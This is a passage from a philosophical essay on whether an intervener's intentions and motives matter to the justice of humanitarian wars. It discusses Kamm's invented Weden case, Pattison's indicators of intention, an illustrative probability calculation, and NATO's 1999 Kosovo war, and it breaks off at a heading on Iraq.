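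Self-interest may even make an intervener more useful. A state that acts only from sympathy can lose its resolve when losses mount. In October 1993, eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, the capital of Somalia. Within days President Clinton announced that American forces would leave by the following spring. The United States had little at stake in Somalia apart from the relief effort, so it could easily decide that the effort no longer justified the losses. Vietnam lost far more soldiers in Cambodia and stayed for a decade, because it needed to keep the Khmer Rouge from returning to its border.

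But an interest commits a state only to what serves that interest. A neighbour that wants refugees to go home has a reason to stay until their villages are safe, because they will not return before then. A state that wants a naval base has a reason to stay until it has the base, and may then lose interest in the villages' safety. It may also stay long after everyone would be better off without it. The argument from commitment therefore works best for interests that the intervener can satisfy only by making the victims safe.

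### Kamm's invented war

Vietnam's war in Cambodia is an imperfect test of the irrelevance view because Vietnam had a second just cause, self-defence. The Khmer Rouge had attacked it, and a state that fights to stop attacks on its own people has the right intention for a war of self-defence. A defender of the necessity view could call at least the first part of the war just on those grounds. A better test would involve an intervener that nobody has attacked and that does not care about the victims.

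Kamm invented a case in which Germany starts a genocidal war against Norway. The leaders of an imaginary country called Weden go to war against Germany and end the genocide, but their only aim is to get cheap oil. In a version with a worse motive, they want to kill certain civilians whom they would otherwise have no right to kill. They know their war will stop the genocide, and they would not fight if it didn't, but only because they would then have no excuse to offer other countries.

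According to Blum and Goldberg, Kamm considers Weden's war permissible given this knowledge and this condition, as long as Weden does not kill civilians in any other way, or in greater numbers, than a well-intentioned and properly fought intervention would as a side effect. Weden has then done nothing wrong, though it may deserve no gratitude. In *Summary of Ethics for Enemies*, Kamm (2014) concludes more generally that starting a war can be just even if the state lacks a right reason for doing so.

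The argument relies on a distinction between doing something because it will have an effect and doing it in order to produce that effect. Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, gives the example of someone who decides to go on living because she will not be in pain. Her decision depends on being free from pain, but she does not go on living in order to be free from pain. Kamm's test is whether the agent would do anything extra to bring about the effect if it failed to occur. An agent who would not, even if it were easy and safe, did not intend the effect.

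Seumas Miller doubts that ending the genocide is merely a condition of Weden's intervention. His review of *Ethics for Enemies* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a version in which Weden expects a grateful Norway to favour it in later oil negotiations. Weden then needs the genocide to end to get what it wants, so ending it is part of the plan. If Miller is right, Weden has a protective intention and a selfish motive, and some defenders of the necessity view could accept its war. His objection is weaker against the version in which Weden wants civilians dead, because saving Norwegians does nothing to bring about those civilians' deaths.

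The legal scholars Blum and Goldberg compare Weden to a jealous tennis player. Roger hates his rival Rafa, who always beats him. One evening he sees Rafa assaulting a stranger, and nobody else can help. Roger smashes Rafa's ankle with a plank. This saves the stranger, but Roger wanted only to cripple Rafa and would not have dared to without the excuse.

They find no clear answer to this case in American law, but they think the law's structure counts against Roger. The law first forbids people to injure one another, then gives a privilege to those who use force to defend someone, and finally withdraws the privilege from those who abuse it. For example, a professor who makes an honest mistake in a job reference can usually escape liability for libel. But the professor loses that protection by lying, out of malice, that a student has a drinking problem, even if the professor also knows that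 the student is unfit for the job and would not have lied without knowing this.

The reference letter is a poor comparison for Weden because the malicious professor tells a lie. The student can complain about the lie without mentioning the malice behind it, and an honest professor would have written a different letter. Roger's blow is a better comparison because a well-meaning passer-by might have struck the same blow, but the law gives no clear answer in that case.

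Blum and Goldberg also think their account captures a distinction that Kamm's misses. They imagine that Sweden goes to war to end the genocide, but would not do so if Norwegian oil didn't help to cover the cost. Kamm seems to treat Sweden and Weden as equally permissible. Blum and Goldberg think they are quite different, because Sweden is looking for a way to do the right thing while Weden is looking for a way to get away with something. Most people will share this reaction. But Kamm can explain it by saying that Sweden's leaders are better people, and the reaction alone doesn't show that Weden should have stayed out of the war.

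It is hard to say what Roger should do if his blow would be wrong. He could leave Rafa alone, but then the stranger suffers because of Roger's spite. He could hit Rafa purely for the stranger's sake, but people cannot change their motives at will, and the stranger needs help now. Kamm gives a very similar example of her own, in which a bystander sees a criminal attacking someone but has no duty to help, because of the danger. He steps in only when he recognises the attacker as an enemy he would love to hurt. Kamm says he commits no crime and does nothing impermissible, provided that injuring the attacker is necessary to stop the attack.

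Blum and Goldberg also argue that if a rule openly accepts opportunists, people may learn to be opportunists, and the whole system of rules may work less well. They admit this is speculative. It is more plausible for states than for tennis players, since governments study one another's excuses and reuse them. It is a reason for care in writing public rules about intervention, but Weden's war might be permissible even if such a rule should forbid it. Blum and Goldberg themselves separate law from morality in this way. The UN Charter does not require a right intention for self-defence, but they deny that this supports Kamm, because they think its drafters cared more about peace than justice.

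### Would a state with a different aim do the same things?

Roger can strike exactly the blow that a kinder man would have struck, but in war, different motives less often lead to the same action. In the version of Kamm's case that Miller discusses, Weden attacks the Norwegian oil facilities under German control, and this causes Germany to abandon the genocide. A state that wanted to save Norwegians might have first attacked the units doing the killing. If Germany takes six weeks to give up after losing the oil, thousands of people may die whom the other plan would have saved.

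Kamm argues that in some cases where a bad aim changes the plan, one can condemn the new plan without mentioning intention. Suppose an army abandons a strategy that would have spared an ethnic group and adopts one that destroys part of the group, with no military benefit. The switch is evidence of a genocidal intention. It is also impermissible because an army may use only the force it needs for a legitimate aim, and the new strategy kills more civilians without advancing such an aim.

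This does not deal as easily with Weden's delay, because Weden's plan may save fewer people without killing more. Weden could say that it had no duty to fight at all, and that everyone it saved would otherwise have died. The philosopher Joe Horton discusses a similar problem on a smaller scale. A building is about to crush two children, and a passer-by can save one or both of them, but either way it will crush his arms. He is allowed to walk away, because the sacrifice is so great. But if he does make the sacrifice, it is wrong for him to save only one child.

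A defender of the irrelevance view can use the same reasoning against Weden. If Weden could have saved more Norwegians at no greater cost, its plan was wrong, and the same objection would apply to a well-meaning state that chose that plan out of carelessness. So the view can still explain what makes an intervention wrong, because whenever a bad aim leads to a worse plan, its defender can criticise the plan itself.

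But Kamm stipulates that Weden's leaders know their attack will end the genocide, and real leaders never know this. They order the first moves of a war and then make many more decisions as things go wrong. Suppose that Weden captures the oil and the killing continues. If Weden would fight on to preserve its excuse, then by Kamm's test it intends to end the genocide, if only as a means, and its case no longer shows that a war can be permissible without that intention. If it would not fight on, its war is likely to go worse for Norwegians than a rescuer's war would.

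Frowe and Wheeler allow for this problem, because Frowe requires a reasonable expectation that the interveners will help, and Wheeler disqualifies motives that spoil the outcome. Porter (2010), in *The Ethics of Humanitarian Intervention*, goes further. She argues against the trend of dropping right intention in favour of judging interventions by their consequences. She requires interveners to have at least partly altruistic intentions, and to fight in a way that is consistent with the humanitarian purpose and that the innocent people at risk would accept.

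The requirement about fighting could apply without the one about altruism, and a selfish state could obey it. But the state would have to do so repeatedly, often when nobody was watching. Suppose the neighbouring state that invaded to install its friends now holds the capital, while militias are still killing the minority in the hills. The just cause that permitted the invasion remains, but the state has everything it came for and so has no self-interested reason to send its troops further.

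## How can intentions serve as evidence of what an intervener will do?

A government asked to support the neighbour's invasion would want to know whether the troops will go on into the hills. It has no results to judge yet, so it has to predict them. On the evidence view, the intervener's aims matter because they help the government predict the results.

The view's philosophical basis is T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008). As Lillehammer explains in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (2010), Scanlon thinks people confuse whether an agent may do something with whether the agent decided on it in the right way. If someone breaks a promise for selfish reasons, the selfishness is a fault in how they decided, but the act is normally wrong because they promised. Scanlon still gives intentions a role because they have "predictive significance". Someone who breaks a promise in order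 to hurt a friend may well hurt the friend in other ways, and that likely harm can count against the act.

An intervener's aim can help predict many of its choices in a war. If the neighbour wants to save the minority, it has a reason to attack the militias' camps first, to advance more slowly where villages are in the way, and to leave once the villages are safe. If it wants to install its friends, it has a reason to seize the ministries first and to stay until those friends control the army. It might even let the militias keep their weapons in return for supporting the new government. Money, competence and the enemy's resistance also affect what happens, so the aim makes some outcomes more likely but none certain.

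*Humanitarian Intervention*, a March 2026 post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, accepts that an intervention can be justified whatever the leaders' motives, but adds that an invasion without a humanitarian purpose will usually be carried out differently. Its example is the American and Israeli war on Iran. President Trump suggested that unarmed Iranians should shelter until the bombing ended and then overthrow what remained of the regime, a plan the post calls "fantastical".

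Lillehammer doubts that prediction explains everything that is wrong with a bad intention. He imagines someone who truthfully tells a friend's companions that the friend failed badly in a talent competition, solely to humiliate the friend. Lillehammer argues that the humiliation is already wrong whatever the bully does next, even if, as Scanlon could say, the intention also reveals someone who may do worse later. The same is true of an army that parades prisoners through the streets to degrade them. But an order to cross a border is harder to classify this way, since a rescuer and a conqueror can both give it, and the main reason to ask which of them gave it is to predict what they will do next.

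### Pattison's three indicators

Pattison's 2006 thesis and his 2010 book on who should intervene both treat intentions, motives and outcomes separately. He sets motives aside largely because they are hard to discover. In the thesis, he thinks it is extremely difficult to know whether Bill Clinton wanted to intervene in Kosovo because he cared about the Kosovan Albanians or because he hoped to distract voters from the Monica Lewinsky affair.

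Pattison does not define humanitarian interventions by their outcomes, but he stops counting a war as one if the intervener annexes territory or sets up colonial rule, even if the war met his definition when it began. He admits that this exception may conflict with one of his reasons for leaving outcomes out of the definition.

That leaves intentions, for which he proposes three indicators:

- **Stated reasons.** Tesón objects that governments lie about what they are doing, or are mistaken about it. Pattison answers with an argument that Wheeler took from the historian Quentin Skinner: once a government has justified itself by a principle, it has to keep acting in ways compatible with that principle, whether or not it was sincere. His 2026 essay on Iran also looks at whether the humanitarian reasons are consistent and central, and whether the government has a plan for achieving what it says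 it wants.
- **Conduct.** An intervener might open routes for aid or secure natural resources, and it might take more or less care to spare civilians. Likely conduct counts as well as conduct already under way, so observers can begin to apply this indicator before the war.
- **Past behaviour abroad.** What matters is how the state has acted towards other countries. Pattison does not require it to treat its own citizens well, and cites Tanzania in Uganda and the Nigerian-led forces in Liberia and Sierra Leone as interveners that were far from being liberal democracies but had humanitarian purposes.

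By these indicators, neither the 2003 invasion of Iraq nor the 2026 strikes on Iran had a humanitarian intention.

Pattison uses the indicators to classify interventions, not to justify them. In his thesis, an intervener's legitimacy depends mainly on whether it can reasonably expect to be effective, meaning that people will enjoy their basic human rights more in the long term than they would have without the intervention. But he allows that motives may matter instrumentally, if they affect how effective the intervener is. The evidence view extends this to intentions and uses his indicators to forecast effectiveness.

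Pattison infers the lack of a humanitarian intention in Iran partly from the foreseeable harm to civilians. That is reasonable for classifying the war, but it would be circular to then use the inferred intention to predict the same harm. An indicator is useful for prediction only if it connects something observers already know with something they don't. For instance, if the neighbour has spent months training police who speak the minority's language, it probably means to keep the villages safe after the fighting, even though the training protects nobody yet.

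### An example with invented numbers

We can use probability theory to calculate how much a single act should change an observer's mind, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose an observer thinks an intervener is equally likely to have a protective purpose or some other purpose. The intervener then accepts casualties among its ground troops to shield civilians. The observer thinks a protective intervener would do this with probability 0.6 and any other intervener with probability 0.2.

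In a hypothetical group of 100 interveners, half are protective. Thirty of the protective interveners accept the casualties, as do ten of the others. Because 30 of the 40 that accept the casualties are protective, seeing an intervener accept them raises the observer's estimate that it is protective from 50% to 75%.

Later the intervener refuses to hand the territory over to a neutral administration. The observer thinks a protective intervener would refuse with probability 0.2 and any other with probability 0.6. The estimate falls back to 50%:

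| What the observer has seen | Protective interveners remaining | Other interveners remaining | Estimate that the purpose is protective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Accepts ground casualties to shield civilians | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Also refuses a neutral administration | 6 | 6 | 50% |

The strength of an act as evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose that, before the handover dispute, the intervener's president gives a speech about saving lives, and that nine in ten interveners of either kind would give one. Of the interveners who give the speech, 27 are protective and nine are not, so the estimate stays at 75%. An act that looks humanitarian is no evidence of a humanitarian purpose if interveners with other purposes are just as likely to do it.

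The calculation assumes that, among interveners with the same purpose, those that accept casualties are no more or less likely to refuse the handover. It also allows for only two kinds of intervener, although most real ones have several aims. Suppose the observer adds a third kind, which wants both to protect people and to control the country afterwards, and which would do each of the two acts with probability 0.6. If all three kinds start out equally likely, the two acts together raise the probability of the third kind from 33% to 60%. The acts are therefore good evidence of mixed aims, even though they seemed to cancel out when there were only two kinds. They also suggest that the civilians will be safe but the troops will stay too long, much as happened in Cambodia.

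### Does ignoring worse emergencies reveal a hidden purpose?

A state's record also includes the emergencies in which it did nothing. Selectivity means intervening in some emergencies while ignoring others that are as bad or worse, and critics often treat it as proof that the state's humanitarian reasons are false. The political scientist Mohammed Ayoob, whom Pattison quotes, argues that national interest inevitably intrudes on decisions about where to intervene, so selective interventions lose credibility with many governments.

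Pattison replies that some selectivity is desirable. He imagines humanitarian crises in Chad and Algeria. France could improve matters in Chad at a tolerable cost, but because of its history with Algeria, its troops would meet fierce resistance there and would probably destabilise the region. France should therefore choose Chad. Similarly, nobody should want a foreign army to fight Russia over Chechnya or China over Tibet, since the result could be nuclear war. A protective state and a selfish one would both stay out of Tibet, so staying out is not evidence of either purpose.

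Pattison's harder case involves similar crises in Niger and Mali. The United States could expect to succeed in either country, but intervenes only in Niger, where oil has been found. Pattison still considers this intervention legitimate. He thinks the motive matters little when so many lives are at stake, and that inaction in Mali doesn't change whether the United States will succeed in Niger. In his view, critics should condemn the inaction in Mali instead.

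That seems right as a judgement about legitimacy, but the neglect of Mali is still evidence of the government's intentions. Suppose a government that wanted to protect people would have chosen Niger half the time, and one that wanted oil would always have chosen it. Someone who first thought the two motives equally likely should then lower the probability that the government is protective to one in three. How much this should worry people in Niger depends on where they live. In Pattison's example, violence makes the oil hard to reach, so even a government that cares only about oil has to end the violence around the wells. It has much less reason to protect a town 500 kilometres away.

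Limited means are a good explanation for ignoring an emergency when the state's army is busy elsewhere or when ending that emergency would take far more resources, but a poor one for neglecting measures that take few resources. A government with no troops to spare can still condemn the killing, admit refugees and stop selling weapons to those responsible. If it does these things in Mali while fighting in Niger, it probably lacks the means to do more. But a shortage of troops doesn't explain why it would arm the killers in Mali.

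### Objections to the evidence view

Leaders know that others are watching them and can stage evidence of their intentions. If interveners with other purposes learn to accept ground casualties for the sake of appearances, the probability that they will accept them might rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Accepting casualties would then raise a 50% estimate that an intervener means to rescue people to only about 55%. Speeches are the easiest evidence to stage, so they should count for least. Few governments will keep sacrificing soldiers for appearances. Skinner's argument also offers some reassurance, because a government that has to keep up the appearance of rescuing people may end up rescuing them. But it has to do this only while others are watching, and there may be few journalists in the hills to see what it does.

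Stefano Recchia, a scholar of international relations, proposes a test that is harder to fake. In *Authorising humanitarian intervention* (Recchia 2016), he argues that a state should always seek approval from the UN Security Council or a suitable regional organisation. Other members can then examine the state's intelligence, send observers to the territory and ask whether the state has the will to complete the intervention. A state that refuses this scrutiny outright raises doubts about its purpose. Recchia gives no weight to improvised coalitions, so his test is stricter than the commission's check on whether several states act together.

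When approval is easy to get, it is weaker evidence of what an intervener will do. In 2011 many governments already favoured action in Libya, so according to Recchia the United States did not have to produce much evidence of atrocities. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, but within weeks the interveners turned to overthrowing the government, so the vote was poor evidence that their aims would stay limited.

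Bad actors can do good, as Vietnam did in Cambodia. This is consistent with the evidence view, on which a selfish aim is a reason for doubt that other facts can outweigh. The doubt should also depend on what the aim requires the intervener to do. In a chapter of Coady, Dobos and Sanyal's *Challenges for Humanitarian Intervention* (2018), Chrisantha Hermanson considers an intervener that wants a friendly government in the country it invades. If installing that government is a means of ending the atrocities, she does not regard it as an unjust use of force. If it is unnecessary for that purpose, she still accepts it as long as the aim is not itself unjust, the intervener does not use force to achieve it, and the population consents. Distinguishing aims that require additional acts from those that do not is useful for prediction, because a neighbour that will get its friendly government simply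 by ending the massacre has no reason to do anything else.

Observers can also make forecasts without knowing anyone's purpose. A study by Matthew Krain, cited in a review of that book, found that the likelihood of atrocities escalating was two in three without an intervention and one in three with a multilateral humanitarian one. States may choose easier cases, so the interventions may not account for the whole difference. Still, such figures are a sensible starting point for a forecast, which observers can then adjust using evidence about a particular intervener's aims.

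Once the results of an intervention are known, the intervener's aims add little evidence about them. If the minority is living safely two years after the invasion, we don't need evidence of the government's aims to judge whether the invasion would leave it safe. Defenders of the necessity view will find it strange that a wicked aim gradually stops mattering because the war went well. Those who hold the evidence view have to accept that implication, although they can add that the aim still helps to predict what the same government will do in the next war, and to decide whether those who supported this one had good reason to.

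### Does a permissive rule invite pretexts?

A forecast about one intervention leaves out how that intervention affects other states. Dorf on Law warns that if governments accept humanitarian reasons for war, powerful states will use them as pretexts. Hitler claimed to be protecting ethnic Germans when he moved against Czechoslovakia, and Vladimir Putin made similar claims about ethnic Russians in eastern Ukraine. Recchia gives Russia's 2008 war in Georgia and the 1983 American invasion of Grenada as further examples.

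The worry that states will abuse a right to intervene is as old as the legal doctrine. Grotius answered that a right does not end because evil men abuse it, since pirates also sail the sea and brigands also carry weapons. Vattel thought this answer far too permissive.

A modern version of Grotius's reply is that people who commit assault sometimes falsely claim self-defence, yet nobody concludes that real victims may not fight back. Dorf on Law raises this objection and answers that a court can reject an individual's false claim, whereas no comparable authority can reliably stop a state. Domestic law also has rules for people who manufacture their excuse. In Texas, as Blum and Goldberg explain, someone who provokes an attack as a pretext for killing the attacker loses the right to plead self-defence. A state that arms rebels abroad, hoping that their government will respond with a massacre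 and so supply a pretext for intervention, is unlikely to face a judge. The Dorf on Law post argues that because international order relies so heavily on shared norms, even an honest humanitarian war by a powerful state makes it harder to resist later dishonest ones. It concludes that the threshold for such wars should be very high, but not that they are always wrong.

Weak enforcement cannot be the whole answer, because states also lie about self-defence, and hardly anyone wants to abolish their right to it. A better explanation may be that states need that right, and that an armed attack is usually easier to verify than an impending massacre. Hitler and Putin made humanitarian claims even though there was no accepted legal right of humanitarian intervention, so their cases show that the excuse is attractive, but not that a permissive rule would make its use more common.

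*Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War* (Goodman 2006) draws on empirical research to argue the opposite, that legalising intervention without Security Council approval should in important respects discourage wars with ulterior motives. Skinner's point about justifications suggests how this might work. A government that has told its voters it is fighting to save a minority may find it hard to keep fighting to take a province once the minority is safe. But this depends on voters being able to find out what is happening and punish a government that misled them.

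Goodman quotes another lawyer, Oscar Schachter, who proposed keeping the prohibition while letting states quietly tolerate justified violations. Schachter expected other governments to pardon an intervener when the need was evident and "the humanitarian intention is clear". Even under this compromise, other governments would have to judge the intervener's purpose, and some of them would be its rivals.

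According to van Goozen's *Challenging Humanitarian Intervention?* (2018), the philosopher Marco Meyer worries that states which cannot trust one another's reasons for intervening will become less willing to obey the rules that keep the peace, even when the intervener is sincere. The reviewer who cites Krain finds this implausible, because modern intelligence services should be able to work out an intervener's motives. They can observe troops and supplies, but rivals with different initial suspicions may interpret the same observations differently. In the invented example, an observer who began at 50% reached 75% after seeing the intervener accept casualties. A rival that began at 10% would reach only 25% on the same evidence.

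## What did Kosovo show about acting for several reasons at once?

When the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the Western military alliance, went to war over Kosovo in 1999, its friends and enemies drew opposite conclusions about its aims. Kosovo was a province of Serbia, then part of Yugoslavia, and nearly nine in ten of its people were ethnic Albanians. The Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic ended its autonomy in 1989. After years of mostly peaceful resistance, Albanian rebels began attacking Serbian police, and Serbian forces responded with massacres in the villages. About 2,000 people died in the year before NATO acted, and several hundred thousand fled their homes. Peace talks at Rambouillet and then Paris collapsed on 19 March, when the Yugoslav delegation rejected terms that the Albanians had signed. NATO began bombing on 24 March without authorisation from the UN Security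 Council, where Russia was committed to a veto, and continued for 78 days. During the bombing, Serbian forces killed roughly 10,000 Albanians and drove more than 800,000 out of the country, while NATO's bombs killed about 500 civilians. Milosevic withdrew his forces in June, and most of the refugees soon went home.

### The reasons leaders gave

In his *Address to the Nation on Airstrikes Against Serbian Targets*, delivered on the first night of the bombing, Clinton (1999) gave three reasons for it: to protect thousands of people in Kosovo, to prevent a wider war and to stand with America's allies. He called ending the killing "a moral imperative" and said it was also important to the national interest. He warned that refugees could overwhelm Kosovo's small neighbours and that the fighting could eventually draw in American allies. He also said that if NATO ignored massacres near its borders,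 it would discredit an alliance on which American security had rested for fifty years.

NATO's credibility had two roles in Clinton's argument for bombing. When he described the mission, he began with the need to show that NATO was serious, so that Serbia's leaders would change course. Here credibility was a means of protecting the Kosovars, since an army won't stop for a threat it doesn't believe. But when he warned about discrediting NATO, he was defending an American interest that would have existed whoever the victims were. Using NATO's credibility to protect the Kosovars was part of his intention, while defending the American interest was part of his motive. Both led to the same order to bomb, so we can't tell from the order which mattered more to him.

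Four weeks later the British prime minister spoke in Chicago. Blair (1999), in *The Blair Doctrine*, called the war just because it was based on values and not on territorial ambitions. He then proposed five questions for deciding when to intervene:

1. Are we sure of our case?
2. Have we exhausted diplomacy?
3. Are there military operations that we can sensibly undertake?
4. Are we prepared for the long term?
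5. Do we have national interests involved?

Blair said these were not absolute tests. The fifth is still surprising given the requirement of right intention, because it counts the intervener's own interests as a reason for going to war. The strategist Lawrence Freedman had supplied ideas for the speech, and in Freedman (2019), *How NATO support for military intervention came and went*, he recalls his surprise that they appeared with only limited changes. Freedman (2017), *Force and the international community*, compares Blair's criteria with the just-war tradition and with the tests set by Caspar Weinberger and Colin Powell, American officials who wanted to keep their country out of ill-considered wars. Weinberger's first test, in 1984, was whether vital interests were at stake. Such a test protects a country's soldiers from wars that its voters will soon abandon, while the requirement of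 right intention is supposed to protect people abroad from the intervening government.

Blair also claimed that "values and interests merge", because Britain is safer when other countries respect liberty and the rule of law. If that were always true, every massacre would engage Britain's interests and his fifth question would be pointless. He evidently didn't believe it so strictly, since he said it mattered that Kosovo lay in a combustible part of Europe. In *Ten years on, I still believe in the need for Western intervention*, Blair (2009) described the doctrine as justifying intervention in a humanitarian crisis as well as when a nation's interests are directly engaged, which implies that a crisis can be enough even when those interests aren't engaged.

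Historians disagree about why Tony Blair supported intervention in Kosovo. *'Tony's war' Blair, Kosovo and the interventionist impulse in British foreign policy* contrasts the conventional account, in which he acted from moral obligation after earlier British failures in the Balkans, with a revisionist one centred on domestic politics.

### Chomsky's critique and the replies

The linguist and political critic Noam Chomsky rejected the humanitarian account altogether. *Crisis in the Balkans* (Chomsky, 1999) argued that NATO's "credibility" meant other countries' fear of American violence, and that Blair understood the word as a Mafia don would. His book *A New Generation Draws The Line* cites Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, who said that ethnic cleansing happens in dozens of countries and cannot be the reason to intervene. Berger said the interests at stake in Kosovo were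 NATO's credibility and keeping refugees from overwhelming neighbouring countries.

Berger's apparent admission was meant to reassure people who thought the administration too idealistic. Senator John McCain had mocked its approach as "foreign policy as social work". When an audience demands to hear about the national interest, a speech about it is no better evidence of motive than a speech about saving lives.

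Chomsky relied more on what the United States was doing elsewhere. In Colombia, the government and its paramilitary associates were killing about as many people a year as were being killed in Kosovo, and the United States was sending more arms and training there than to any other country in the hemisphere. More than a million Kurds fled the Turkish countryside between 1990 and 1994 while Turkey's army attacked it with mostly American weapons. Chomsky holds that any right of humanitarian intervention depends on the intervener's good faith, which outsiders must judge by the intervener's record. Western governments did not assume Iran was acting in good faith when it offered to protect Bosnians from massacre, and he asks why anyone should assume the United States is.

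Colombia and Turkey are more damaging than ordinary selectivity, because the United States was arming the people doing the killing. They are good evidence that Clinton and Blair were not consistent champions of human rights. Even *Thinking About Human Rights Interventionism*, a critical review in the American left-wing magazine Dissent, grants Chomsky this point. The two cases are weaker evidence about Kosovo itself, because a government might overlook an ally's crimes and still sincerely want to stop an adversary's.

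Some defenders of the war didn't need to deny any of this. Dissent's *Editor's Page* argued that one can favour an action while distrusting the actor, and gave Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia as an example. A comment in Dissent (1999) recalled that earlier generations of the left had supported the British Empire's action against the slave trade, though Britain's motives were hardly pure. Other supporters answered the charge of double standards by pointing out that they had also opposed American policy in Turkey and East Timor. New Politics' *Reflections on NATO and Kosovo* replied that the consistency and motives of the people running the war mattered, not the consistency of its supporters. That is correct for predicting how the war would go, since the supporters didn't decide how it was fought.

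Chomsky treated one part of the Rambouillet terms as a provocation that Milosevic was bound to refuse, because it gave NATO peacekeepers free movement throughout Yugoslavia. Shugarman disputes this on the facts in *Chomsky's Rejection of Humanitarian Intervention*, replying that the wording largely copied the 1995 Dayton agreement on Bosnia, which Milosevic had accepted. But the Dayton clause he quotes covers Bosnia and Croatia, whereas the Rambouillet clause extended to Serbia itself. The similar wording makes a deliberate trap less likely, though Milosevic had more reason to object to the Rambouillet clause than to the Dayton one.

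### Conduct during and after the bombing

Clinton said on the first night of the bombing that he did not intend to send troops to fight in Kosovo. NATO's aircraft mostly flew above 15,000 feet to avoid Serbian air defences, and the alliance lost no pilots in combat. From that height pilots could destroy barracks and bridges, but they could do little about policemen going from house to house with rifles. They also made terrible mistakes, including bombing a column of refugees near Gjakova on 14 April, which killed about seventy people. Dissent's editor's page quotes Michael Walzer asking whether a country is qualified to intervene if it cannot put its soldiers at risk.

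The decision to fight only from the air is only weak evidence against a protective purpose. Critics infer that a government that cared about the Kosovars would have risked more for them. On the invented probabilities used earlier, seeing an intervener refuse to accept ground casualties would lower an observer's confidence in a protective purpose from 50% to 33%. But a protective government also had reasons to avoid a ground war. Shugarman notes that high mountains surround Kosovo and there are few ways in. New Politics, which criticized the air campaign, warned that an invasion could kill a great many Albanians. It cited the battle for Manila in 1945, when as many as 100,000 non-combatants died, some from American artillery fire.

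The bombing's worst consequence for the people it was meant to help was the surge in expulsions. Within two weeks some 350,000 people had fled. Three days into the campaign, NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said it was "entirely predictable" that Serbian violence would intensify. Chomsky concludes that the United States chose a course it expected to worsen the catastrophe. Shugarman answers that some NATO leaders expected Milosevic to give way before the bombing or soon after it started, and found it unthinkable that he would try to expel so many people so quickly.

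Shugarman is probably right about the scale, but the leaders knew of the danger. Clinton warned on 24 March that Serbia might intensify its assault and promised "a forceful response" if it did, but he had no force ready that could protect people on the ground. This is better evidence of poor planning than of a hidden purpose, because leaders who cared only about NATO's reputation would also have wanted to avoid weeks of televised expulsions.

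After the expulsions, NATO's concern for its reputation began to help the refugees. Blair had publicly made their return one of NATO's five objectives, and said that the alliance would not have succeeded until they could go home. A settlement that left them in camps would then have humiliated the alliance. Fear of humiliation would have helped the refugees much less if NATO's leaders had defined success as destroying Milosevic's air force.

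In June 1999 the Security Council placed Kosovo under UN administration, with a NATO-led force to keep order, and NATO troops were still there 25 years later. The United States also built a large military base there, which is consistent with Chomsky's suspicions. But handing civil government to the UN fits less well with a plan for American control, because Russia and China could veto any change to the arrangement.

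The peacekeepers protected the province's minorities much less well. Returning Albanians took revenge on Serbs and Roma, killing hundreds and driving tens of thousands from their homes. Grynaviski's account of right intention requires an intervener to be able to endorse what the victims will be free to do after their rescue. NATO's governments condemned the revenge attacks, but an intervener that had taken this requirement seriously beforehand would have prepared to police both communities from the first day.

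### "Illegal but legitimate"

The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, set up on the Swedish prime minister's initiative, published its report in 2000. In the findings that Balkan Witness reproduces, the commission concluded that the intervention was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it beforehand. The commission considered it justified for two reasons, neither of which concerned NATO's motives: diplomacy had run out, and the intervention freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression.

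The commission did discuss credibility, but as a difficulty with using threats in negotiations. Threatening force violates the UN Charter, and a government that makes such threats must eventually be willing to carry them out to be believed. The commission still doubted that better diplomacy would have settled Kosovo's future, because the minimum the Albanians would accept was incompatible with the minimum Belgrade would accept.

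The commission gave purpose more weight in its proposals for later interventions. It wanted the direct protection of victims to be the overriding aim at every stage, from the first threat onwards, and it ruled out territorial and economic goals as justifications. These conditions are close to the primary purpose test, although the commission had not used any such test to reach its verdict on NATO. The difference makes sense, because the commission knew the outcome of the Kosovo war but could not predict those of later interventions.

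### Where the three views part

Suppose Clinton gave exactly the orders we know he gave, but a historian found a private note in which he admitted that he cared only about NATO's credibility.

Clinton would fail a test of complete disinterestedness even without the note, because he gave self-interested reasons for the war on television. With the note, he would also fail the primary purpose test if "primary" means that NATO would have fought with nothing to gain. If it means that protection took priority when aims conflicted, his orders matter more than his private feelings. On Mill's distinction between intention and motive, the note would reveal a selfish motive but not a wrong intention, because the refugees' return was part of the plan whatever Clinton hoped to gain from it. The note would clearly make the war unjust only under versions of the necessity view that require good motives as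 well as good intentions.

On the irrelevance view, the note would change only our opinion of Clinton. The war could still have been impermissible. Frowe asks whether it was reasonable to expect the interveners' actions to help, and Chomsky's charge that the bombing would predictably make things worse would count just as heavily if NATO's leaders had had purely good motives. This charge is the stronger part of his case because it doesn't depend on guessing at American motives. Whether it succeeds depends on what Serbian forces would have done without the bombing, and they had already massed for an offensive.

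On the evidence view, the note's use depends on when someone reads it. A reader in March 1999 would have expected NATO to keep going until Milosevic gave in, but not to risk many soldiers to protect villagers in the meantime. That forecast would have been fairly accurate, and better than one based on Clinton's talk of a moral imperative. Today the note would mostly help readers decide how far to trust the next president who gives a similar speech.

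### Russia's use of Kosovo

Russia opposed NATO's bombing in 1999. It objected again in 2008, when Kosovo declared independence and the United States and most of its allies recognised it. That August, after a war with Georgia, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions. President Dmitry Medvedev argued that the West could not deny them what it had allowed the Kosovars. Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. On the day he ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, he recalled that NATO had bombed Belgrade without the Security Council's approval, and claimed to be protecting people from genocide.

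The comparison with Crimea is poor, because nobody was massacring or expelling Crimea's Russian speakers and no NATO country annexed Kosovo. But Kosovo was still useful to Russia because NATO had acted without a mandate and NATO members had later recognised a new state. Purer motives in Washington would not have changed either fact.

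## Could the Iraq war be justified on humanitarian grounds?

In March 2003, four years after bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo, the United States and Britain again went to war without the Security Council's approval. They invaded Iraq with about 150,000 troops, and within three weeks had taken Baghdad and ended Saddam Hussein's rule. Defenders of the Kosovo war had described it as a rescue since the first night of bombing, but most of the humanitarian case for the Iraq war came after the invasion.

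### The reasons given in 2003

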